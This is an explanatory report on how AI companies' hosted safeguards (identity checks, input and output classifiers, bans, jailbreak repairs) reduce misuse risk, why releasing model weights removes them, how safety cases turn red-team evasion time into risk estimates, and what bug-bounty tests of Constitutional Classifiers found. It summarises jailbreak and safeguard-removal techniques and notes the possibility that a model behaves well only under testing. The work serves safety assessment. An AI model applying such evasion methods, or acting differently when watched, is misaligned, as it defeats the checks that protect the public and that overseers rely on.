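# Hosted AI safeguards in risk assessments, and what is left of them when model weights are released

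## Which controls exist only while a company hosts its model?

Hosted safeguards are controls that an AI company can apply to a model because the model runs on computers the company controls. They include automatic filters on requests and answers, identity checks, limits on use, account monitoring and bans. Companies rely on them most for models that might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and their risk assessments often count the safeguards as reducing the danger. All of these controls require people to use the model through the company, so a company that releases the model's weights can't apply them to copies that other people run.

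In practice, a trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus ordinary software that uses them to turn a text into a reply. In a hosted deployment, the developer keeps the file, and users reach the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, from models that a company keeps for internal use to full release of weights, data and code, and places the critical boundary where the weights become public.

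People often call published models "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The omission makes the model harder for researchers to reproduce, but doesn't stop anyone from running it. Developers publish weights despite the loss of control because doing so has benefits, including private local use, adaptation to neglected languages and independent auditing.

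### One request, from account to ban

Someone who wants a hosted model's help with a dangerous pathogen first needs an account, and the company may check who they are, a process banks call know-your-customer (KYC). According to *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, individuals need a physical government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, while organisations also supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. Anthropic applies the check only in some cases, so plenty of accounts presumably have had less verification. Accounts also have a rate limit, which caps how many requests they may send in a given time.

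The request then goes to an input classifier, a separate model that scores it for signs of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of controls for a hypothetical developer. In that design, the input classifier immediately rejects a harmful request and logs the incident. Requests that pass reach the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. An output classifier then examines the question and answer together, and it can also block the answer and log the incident.

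A company that hosts its model can do more than allow or block a request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company's system can add instructions to the model's standing prompt to steer its reply. For Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model with strong cyber abilities, Anthropic redirects blocked requests to an older, less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse more broadly when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk. The weights contain this trained behaviour, but the flag comes from the hosting service, so a copy of the weights alone would not include any information about which users to flag.

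Even if the person in the example already has an answer, the company still has the log and can run slower checks on it later. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that an offline classifier can outperform a real-time one because nobody is waiting for it and it can use more computing power. The company can also condense many exchanges into summaries and look for a pattern across a whole account, which matters when each message seems harmless alone. If the pattern looks bad enough, the company can penalize the account. In the design of Clymer and colleagues, the penalties run from a temporary suspension through a warning to a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. KYC matters here too, because a ban has little effect on someone who can quickly open a new account.

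The company can also use the log to find jailbreaks, the techniques by which users get past safeguards. The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. Anthropic estimated in its 2025 report that adjusting its real system's classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days, and that responding to a fundamental weakness takes weeks to months.

Hosting also lets a company apply different rules to different users of the same weights, such as a biosecurity laboratory and an anonymous hobbyist. Anthropic exempts some users from its real-time classifiers where their legitimate work requires it, after manually vetting their organisation and its information security.

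### What a downloaded copy leaves behind

The table lists these controls. It also includes the guard model, a ready-made classifier that developers sometimes publish with the weights and that downloaders can run on their own machines.

| Control | Where it runs | What it acts on | When it acts | Does it still bind someone who has downloaded the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (KYC) check | Developer's account system or a verification firm | A person or organisation | Before the answer | No |
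| Vetted exemptions | Developer's account system | A person or organisation | Before the answer | No; every downloader gets the same file |
| Rate limit | Developer's servers | An account | Before the answer | No; only the downloader's hardware sets a limit |
| Input classifier | Developer's servers | A message | Before the answer | No |
| Response steering | Developer's servers | A message or conversation | Before or during the answer | No |
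| Refusal training | Inside the weights | A message or conversation | During the answer | Yes, until someone trains it away |
| Output classifier | Developer's servers | A message and its answer | During the answer or just after the model produces it | No |
| Log and later review | Developer's servers and staff | Conversations and accounts | After the answer | No; the developer receives no log |
| Warning, suspension, ban | Developer's account system | An account, or a person if KYC works | After the answer | No |
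| Report to the authorities | Developer's staff | A person | After the answer | No; the developer has no usage record to report |
| Patch for a new jailbreak | Developer's servers and weights | Every user of the service | After discovery | No; existing copies stay as they were |
| Withdrawal of access | Developer's servers | One account, a group or everyone | At any time | No |
| Guard model shipped with the weights | Downloader's computer | A message or its answer | Before or after the model answers | Only if the downloader runs it |

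For most rows, the last column follows from the second. A filter on the developer's servers cannot check a conversation that never passes through them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that downloaders can retrain the model, strip out its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools or pass it on without the developer knowing. The developer therefore loses both the ability to block a given answer and a way to learn which answers it should have blocked.

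Unlike hosted controls, refusal training changes the weights themselves, so it remains when they are released. A newly downloaded model will still decline many harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, notes that open and closed models can both have such safeguards, but that a malicious user can remove them far more easily from an open model, for instance through further training. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, judges in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods, including those designed to resist this kind of tampering.

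The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated users as the greater concern. Tse and colleagues likewise expect the risk from the largest models to concentrate among well-resourced actors, since serving and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But they also observe that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else to download. Once that happens, a lack of skill no longer stops other users, and the remaining barrier is the hardware needed to run the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions retrained specifically to disable their safeguards.

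Guard models fare worse against a determined user, who can simply leave them switched off. Casper and colleagues call such external filters trivial to disable, and the UK AI Security Institute uses nearly the same words. Both still see a use for them. A guard model can catch accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misusers, and give an honest company that builds a product on the weights a starting point. Such a company may well add its own accounts, filters and bans, so its customers face hosted safeguards again. But anyone who dislikes those rules can download the weights and run the model themselves.

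Hosted safeguards are imperfect, but while a company hosts its model, it can find out about a failure and respond. Users do find jailbreaks, and some developers sell hosted fine-tuning, a service for retraining a model through the API. Tse and colleagues note that this can override a model's refusals even though the developer keeps the weights. Open releases can also weaken other companies' defences, because attackers may use an open model to search, unobserved, for flaws that a similar closed model shares.

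### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that hosts its model can withdraw it, change its safeguards and restore it to some users before others, and Anthropic did all of this within about three weeks in 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling Claude Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the bypass technique, restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and reopened Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The episode is strong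 evidence of the control a host has over its model, though not of a danger averted, since Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed nothing that weaker models could not do.

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, because copies people had already downloaded would keep working even if OpenAI published a corrected version. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

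Even a few hours after release, it can be too late to withdraw a model's weights. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it the same day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. Nobody had shown that WizardLM 2 was dangerous, but the same thing would have happened if it had been.

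The UK AI Security Institute points out that taking down the official download can still slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement may make the old model obsolete sooner. Neither step affects copies people have already downloaded. A developer can therefore release a hosted model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. Theft would have the same effect as publication for whoever held the stolen file, which is why Anthropic's 2025 report lists theft of its weights among the ways around its safeguards, though the company considers this unlikely.

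### The controls inside a risk rating

Developers and their reviewers increasingly use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold in a stated setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes safety cases as arguments that specific AI systems are safe in given deployment contexts. A model behind an API and the same model on someone else's computer are in different contexts.

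Such an argument compares two estimates. Pre-mitigation risk is the expected annual harm if the model is available and answers every request. Post-mitigation risk is the expected annual harm if the model is available with its safeguards working. The difference is the risk-reduction credit, the amount that the assessment subtracts for the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer might calculate it from how long testers take to get past the controls. In practice, the credit is often an unquantified judgement. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm by this route were not yet feasible. It argued instead that its safeguards put significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, which still gives credit for the same controls.

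The example safety case depends on hosting in two ways. One of its main claims is that the safeguards will keep working for as long as the deployment lasts. It also assumes that the developer will respond when the estimated risk approaches the threshold, by repairing a safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. Releasing the weights removes most of the safeguards and the developer's power to respond. Clymer and colleagues state that their scope is controls on an API.

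The main evaluation tests refusal training and the classifiers together and leaves account bans for separate study. That is sensible for a hosted product, where an attacker has to beat the whole system. But the result doesn't show how much of the protection credited to these safeguards came from refusal training, the only one that would remain if the weights were released.

Some developers host a model before releasing its weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, report that in 2026 the company first had vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access through an API, and released the full weights once safety evaluations were complete. If a company rates such a model acceptable during the API stage, counting classifiers, monitoring and bans, the rating depends on controls that won't apply to the downloaded weights. The pre-mitigation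 estimate is a closer guide to the risk after release, since it is made for a model that answers everything. Even that estimate may be too low, because people who download the model can train it further for a harmful purpose, which assessors of the hosted version had no need to try.

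## How does a safety case turn safeguards into a lower risk estimate?

Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a source of delay. In their example safety case, someone who wants dangerous help from a hosted model can eventually get it, but first has to spend time working around refusals, classifiers and bans. Few people can spend unlimited time on a project, so the delay means fewer of them succeed each year. The developer pays testers to measure the delay, then converts it into expected harm with a formula called the uplift model.

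The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on the paper with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT to make tests of safeguards useful for decisions about deployment. A developer can't judge whether a model is safe enough to offer from the fact alone that testers need many hours to get past a classifier. In the process set out in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The safety case corresponds to this last step.

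### Measuring the delay

The safety case covers one route to harm, in which a novice uses the model to help make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. An effort counts as an attempt only if the person spends at least two weeks on it. The calculation excludes highly trained scientists and government weapons programmes.

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that such a novice might make. The set covers every stage of the project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would produce. The developer chooses the mix with help from experts and from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer may use milder ones instead, provided it can show that it trained the safeguards to refuse them as thoroughly as the dangerous ones. The staff who build the safeguards don't see the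 set, because they might tune the system to it and make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, then tries to get the requests answered. Some members are contractors with a record of evading safeguards, who earn a flat wage plus a bonus for pushing up the risk estimate. Others are members of the public in a bug bounty programme, who earn money only when they get a request answered. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. It also avoids testers who own shares in the company, because they might prefer the model to pass.

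Several rules make the task easier for the red team than it would be for a novice. Testers can start with whichever requests look easiest, whereas someone trying to make a pathogen needs answers in the order the work requires. Testers can also submit an answer, learn its score and try again, while a novice may not find out that an answer is wrong until an experiment fails. The testers have the same outside resources as a real attacker, including other AI models, a cash budget and any jailbreaks already in circulation. If the rules work as intended, the red team gets past the safeguards faster than novices would, so the estimate overstates the risk.

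The hypothetical developer fixes newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, and its experts judge that a novice can't make use of more than three answers in that time. But a tester who found a good jailbreak could run through the whole set of requests before the next repair, which would make the repairs look useless. So in the test, the developer makes repairs after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

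The test mainly produces a curve showing the total time a user needs to get one request answered, two requests, ten requests and so on. If each request takes a new trick, the curve keeps climbing. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that makes the model answer as if it had no safeguards, the curve is almost flat from then on. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly by company and by risk domain, so a developer can't use another company's curve, or use its own biology curve for cyber misuse.

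The curve leaves out account bans, so the developer separately measures how long they delay users, with a red team that has similar skills and incentives. Experts adjust the result because criminals may have illegal options that hired testers can't use. The developer then adds this delay to the time from the main test. AISI splits the work this way because it is often hard to test every safeguard at once.

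Adding the two delays together is reasonable only if they are separate, and they may overlap. A user whose requests get past the classifiers unnoticed may also avoid the flags that lead to a ban, so bans would add little delay for that user. Experts can allow for this when they adjust the figure, but then an important part of the estimate comes from their judgement rather than from the test.

### From delay to expected harm

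A developer can stop here if getting past the safeguards clearly takes more time than the answers would save, because a novice then gains nothing by trying. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues provide the uplift model, which has the following inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
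| T | Time an actor invests in an attempt, which varies between actors | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no model available | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with a model that answers everything | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when the model answers everything | Experts, using the same tests |
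| E(r) | Total time a user needs to get past the safeguards for r requests | Red-team tests, with the time cost of bans added |

Only E(r) comes from testing the safeguards. All the other inputs except Q would be needed even if the developer had no safeguards, and most of them are expert judgements about people who are trying to stay hidden.

To find the risk in any situation, the developer averages the chance of success over the amounts of time that actors invest, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage per success:

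R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) describes how invested time is distributed among actors, and p(t) is the success curve for the situation in question. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model:

U = R_post − R_none

The paper's equation for R_none appears to misprint p_none as p_pre. The definitions imply p_none. With p_pre, the formula would compare the safeguarded model with the same model without safeguards, so the uplift would never be above zero, however dangerous the model was.

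The developer still needs a success curve for the safeguarded model, p_post. Nobody measures it directly. It comes from shifting the pre-mitigation curve to later times:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The term r/Q is the time a novice takes to make r requests when the model answers all of them. Safeguards add E(r) to that time. For example, a novice who makes three requests a day needs 30 days to make 90 requests without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 60 days with the safeguarded model as after 30 days with the unsafeguarded one.

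In this model, safeguards reduce the risk by making some people run out of time at an earlier point on the path. They don't change what the novice can eventually learn, how many people try, or how much damage a successful attempt does.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented and don't describe any real model or pathogen. People make 100 attempts a year, and D = 1, so the risk is the expected number of successful attempts per year. Half the actors invest one month, 30% invest three months and 20% invest six months.

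Without a model, the chance of success is zero after one month, 0.1% after three and 0.5% after six. With a model that answers everything, the chance grows as follows.

| Months invested | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mitigation chance of success | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1% | 1.6% | 3% |

Now suppose that all the safeguards together, including bans, double the time needed to reach any point on this curve. A person who invests three months gets only as far as they would have got in a month and a half without safeguards, so their chance of success is 0.4% instead of 1%. For the one-month actors it is 0.05%, and for the six-month actors 1%. The post-mitigation risk is therefore:

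100 × (0.5 × 0.05% + 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 1%) = 0.345

The same calculation for each situation gives these results. The last row assumes that, without bans, the remaining safeguards increase the time needed by only half.

| Situation | Success, 1-month actors | Success, 3-month actors | Success, 6-month actors | Risk per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.13 | 0 |
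| Model without safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| All safeguards | 0.05% | 0.4% | 1% | 0.345 | 0.215 |
| All safeguards except bans | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The risk-reduction credit is 1.0 − 0.345 = 0.655. If the developer's threshold is an uplift of 0.3, the model passes because its uplift is 0.215. Without bans, the uplift is 0.42 and the model fails. The decision therefore depends on how much time bans add, which the developer estimated in a separate test and adjusted by expert judgement.

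Removing the bans would raise the risk by 0.205, but it would be misleading to credit bans with 0.205 of the total reduction and the other safeguards with the rest. In this example, bans and the other safeguards each add half of the original time, yet the developer would attribute a reduction of 0.45 to whichever it counts first and 0.205 to the other. This is because the first delay reduces actors' effective working time by a third, while a second delay of the same length reduces it by only another sixth of the original amount. A developer can say what the risk would be without a particular safeguard, but it can't divide the total reduction among safeguards without choosing an order.

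The result also depends heavily on the six-month actors, who make up a fifth of the total but contribute 0.6 to the pre-mitigation risk of 1.0 and 0.2 to the post-mitigation risk of 0.345. If the experts underestimate how many people would work for six months or longer, the estimate will be too low with or without safeguards.

Persistent actors matter even more when the evasion-cost curve is flat. Suppose the safeguards impose a single two-month delay instead of doubling the time, and the user then has a universal jailbreak and meets no further resistance. The one-month actors get nothing from the model. The three-month actors have one useful month left and a 0.2% chance of success. The six-month actors have four useful months and a 1.6% chance, compared with 1% when the safeguards doubled their time. The total risk is 0.38, a little higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the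 six-month actors.

An average delay can also hide differences between users. The paper treats E(r) as a random variable because some people get past safeguards much faster than others. Suppose half of the actors in each group have a working jailbreak from the start, while the other half never get past the safeguards and succeed only as often as they would with no model. The risk is then half of 1.0 plus half of 0.13, or 0.565, and the uplift is 0.435. A developer needs the full range of the red team's results, because reporting only that the typical user faced a very long delay would miss this uplift.

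### What the formula assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that developers can still use the model if they choose inputs that overstate the risk. This is easy in some cases, but in others it is hard to tell which choice is the cautious one.

The formula assumes that the number of attempts per year is the same with and without the model, but a capable model might encourage people who would otherwise not have tried. In the invented example, if there were 125 attempts a year with the safeguarded model and still 100 with no model, the uplift would rise from 0.215 to 0.301, just over the threshold. The formula also uses the same damage per success, D, in both cases. If instead the model's help made each success 25% more damaging, the uplift would again be 0.301.

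Work on cyber misuse suggests that time isn't the only thing AI changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models with separate estimates for the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated total risk in seven of them. Across the scenarios, all four factors contributed to the increase, and none stood out as the main cause. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, so a developer can't use them to work out how much to raise its estimate of the number of attempts.

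*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) leaves time out of the calculation. It multiplies the yearly volume of attacks by the chance of success, the harm per success, and a multiplier for how people can reach the model. The multiplier is 1 for a public API and lower for more restricted access. Unlike the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, this method can account for AI increasing the number of attacks. However, Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers themselves as illustrations and say their evidence is weakest here, whereas a red team can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard.

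Clymer and colleagues also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model has safeguards. But someone who can't get a particular answer might look it up elsewhere and use the model only for the parts it will help with. That person loses less time than E(r) implies. Very strong safeguards could even push p_post below p_none, as if having the model made people worse at the task. In practice, people would stop using the model, so a developer should never let the estimated chance of success fall below the no-model curve.

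Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice makes a fixed number of useful requests per day, Q, and recommend setting Q at an upper bound to be cautious. A higher Q is cautious in the test of repairs, because it gives testers more answers before each fix. In the formula, it can have the opposite effect. If each request takes a certain amount of time to get past the safeguards, more requests mean a longer total delay, which makes the safeguards look more effective.

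In the invented example, suppose the developer finds that the safeguards double the time needed, but real novices need only half as many answers as the developer assumed, and so face half the delay. The time needed then rises by half instead of doubling, the risk is 0.55 instead of 0.345, and the model fails. A cautious developer would therefore try low values of Q as well as high ones.

Even a perfect formula needs credible inputs, and these are scarce for biological misuse. One alternative is to ask experts to estimate the final risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that language models had gained several hypothetical capabilities,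 such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

These percentages combine the number of attempts with their chance of success. A developer could use them to check whether its own inputs produce a believable total, but if the total is not believable, the survey can't show which input is wrong. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold. Their conclusion also applies to the uplift model, which needs much of the same information. Even a developer that measures evasion time to the hour can badly misestimate the number of attempts or the chance that one succeeds.

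Publishing more of the calculation would at least let outsiders check it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report tests of a model both with and without its safeguards, and says that most report only one or the other. In the invented example, if a company published only the post-mitigation risk of 0.345, readers could not tell whether the model was nearly harmless to begin with or whether safeguards had removed two-thirds of the risk.

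### What happens if the safeguards fail after launch

All of these numbers describe the safeguards on the day of the test. Once a model is public, many more people look for jailbreaks, and any of them can share what they find. The hypothetical developer follows three policies to deal with this:

- Before launch, it tests the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and deploys the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
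- While the model is in use, it keeps testing the safeguards. The red team may search for weaknesses for months and can look for jailbreaks that other people have already found.
- If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within one month.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and expect developers to act as fast as they can. They also suggest practising the response before launch. To find out whether a month would be fast enough, they simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that makes all the safeguards stop working at once.

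In the simulation, novices start their attempts at different times. Until the jailbreak appears, they progress at the slower pace the safeguarded model allows. Afterwards they keep their progress and continue at the pace a model without safeguards allows. The simulation runs many times and tracks how the yearly risk changes.

In the invented example, suppose an actor who will spend six months on an attempt is four months in when the jailbreak appears. Because the safeguards doubled the time needed, those four months were worth two, and the chance of success so far is 0.6%. The remaining two months count in full, so the actor ends up where someone without safeguards would be after four months, with a 1.6% chance of success. That chance would have been 1% if the safeguards had held and 3% if they had never existed. People who start after the jailbreak benefit from it throughout, but they still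 need time to finish.

In the simulation, risk rises quickly, though not instantly, after the jailbreak appears and eventually settles at a higher level. With the paper's example settings, it takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that needs one month to respond would have two months to spare. This would be true even if the developer couldn't repair the safeguards and had to restrict access to the model, which it can do only while it hosts the model.

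The three-month figure depends on how long attempts take and how far below the threshold the risk started. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak could well attract new people, and the risk would then cross the threshold sooner. The calculation also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak. If a small group keeps it secret, the month allowed for a response may not begin until long after the group starts using it.

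### Putting the argument together

The safety case arranges these tests, estimates and policies into a set of claims. C0 is the conclusion, and the others support it.

| Claim | What the developer claims | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The model doesn't increase risk from this class of misuse above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | Only one route to harm in this class could push the risk above the threshold | Expert assessment of capability tests |
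| C2 | If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month | The three policies |
| C2.2 | The evaluations don't underestimate the risk up to one month ahead | The red-team test, the ban test, the uplift model and the jailbreak simulation |
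| C2.3 | The estimated risk for that period is below the threshold | The results of the calculation |
| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place or improve for as long as the model is deployed | The developer's commitments, and the view that outsiders are unlikely to be able and willing to remove the safeguards |

This layout lets critics dispute a specific claim. Someone who accepts the red-team results might still reject C1 because experts overlooked another route to harm. That objection would be serious, since the developer tested its safeguards only on requests from the chosen route. Someone else might accept everything under C2 but doubt C3, which would fail if anyone could download the weights and remove the safeguards.

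The argument often relies on experts to judge whether the requests are representative, whether the assumptions are cautious, and whether the inputs to the uplift model are high enough. A developer that employs or pays those experts has an interest in what they conclude. AISI's general advice is to have third parties gather or assess the evidence, and to share the final justification with relevant outsiders for criticism.

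One supporting claim the developer has to defend is that the model behaves the same way in testing as it does for real users. This may become harder as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rejected the possibility that a model might deliberately behave well in tests, partly because the language models of the time didn't seem able to do this reliably. A developer would need new evidence to say the same about a newer model.

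Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none, but advise caution when a decision depends on its details. That caution applies to the invented example, where modest changes to the number of attempts, the request rate or the effect of bans can reverse the decision. Making every input more pessimistic doesn't fully solve the problem, because tests that regularly raise false alarms risk "crying wolf", as Clymer and colleagues put it, and burden companies for no benefit.

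The method suits projects that take weeks or months and require many answers. It works much less well when a few answers are enough to do serious harm. Someone may then need to get past the safeguards only once or twice, so there is little delay to measure, and the harm may be complete before the developer can respond. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast-moving threats as an open question.

Safeguards are also harder to test against misuse with many possible routes to harm, because the developer can't easily write requests that cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as malware tasks that closely resemble legitimate programming. If the red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with more obviously harmful tasks in the same category. The developer would still need experiments or expert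 judgement to support this inference.

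## How strong is the evidence that blocking harmful requests reduces risk?

Developers can show that their classifiers block most harmful requests in a test. They have some evidence of how long a skilled attacker needs to get around the classifiers, but very little evidence of how much harm the classifiers prevent. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses the time an attacker loses to estimate how much harm is prevented. Block rates are the easiest figure for companies to measure, but they don't measure lost time or prevented harm.

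### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier that Anthropic built to guard its models. The output classifier estimates after each token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway. To train both classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what to permit and what to block. The rules for chemistry, for example, permit high-school explanations and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model, which Anthropic trained to answer all requests, then generates examples of permitted and forbidden content for the classifiers to learn from.

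Sharma and colleagues tested for universal jailbreaks and paid less attention to single failures. They argue that a novice gets serious help only if the model answers nearly all the questions that come up in a project, in detail, and reliably enough for someone who can't check the answers.

Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a 90% interval from roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model gives, or more than six in similar detail. One report looked like a success until Anthropic found that a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier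 flagged the answer.

The system in this test was a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions. Anthropic then trained new classifiers for chemical weapons, based on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran automated tests with jailbreaks that were not in their training data. The model refused more than 95% of these attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the compute needed to answer rose by 23.7%. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this later system, so the paper doesn't show that any one system was both as hard to break as the prototype and as practical to use as the later version.

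### A year of attacks and repairs

Later tests suggest that the design, which had held up as a strict prototype, became easier to break once Anthropic tuned it for ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a system that also had separate input and output classifiers, but was tuned to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that get more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the attacks worked on all eight questions, and the testers who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average. The questions and the models behind the classifiers had also changed since the earlier test, which may have contributed to the result.

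The output classifier had no access to the input, and the attackers exploited this. Some disguised the answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of an answer together with the conversation that led to it. This cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic then split the work into two stages. A cheap check runs on all traffic, and a more expensive classifier examines what it flags.

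In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces internally while it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It adds almost no computation, but it is separate from the model, so whoever runs the model decides whether to run the probe.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost of the safeguards, relative to the first system | Refusals on real traffic |
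|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 in the bounty programme | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If it were only as robust as the system in the first row, testers sending 198,000 queries would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. They would still find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming discoveries are independent. The final system is therefore probably more robust, but this test alone isn't enough to establish that.

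Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An unclaimed bounty therefore also doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists.

The evidence on the safeguards' drawbacks is stronger. Anthropic ran the final system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users, and it would have refused 1 query in 2,000 (0.05%). That figure includes justified refusals, so mistaken refusals were no more common than that. Every other system in Cunningham and colleagues' table was already below 0.1%, and two refused less than the final one, though they present the final rate as a large improvement on the 0.38% of 2025. The clearer improvement is in the computation required, which fell by more than 96% from the first system in the table to the last.

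### How long an attacker needs

The discovery times come closer to what a safety case needs. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, less than a working week. By comparison, Clymer and colleagues count only projects of at least two weeks as attempts. If an attacker could find a universal jailbreak that quickly and keep using it, the classifiers would delay a project of several months by only a few days.

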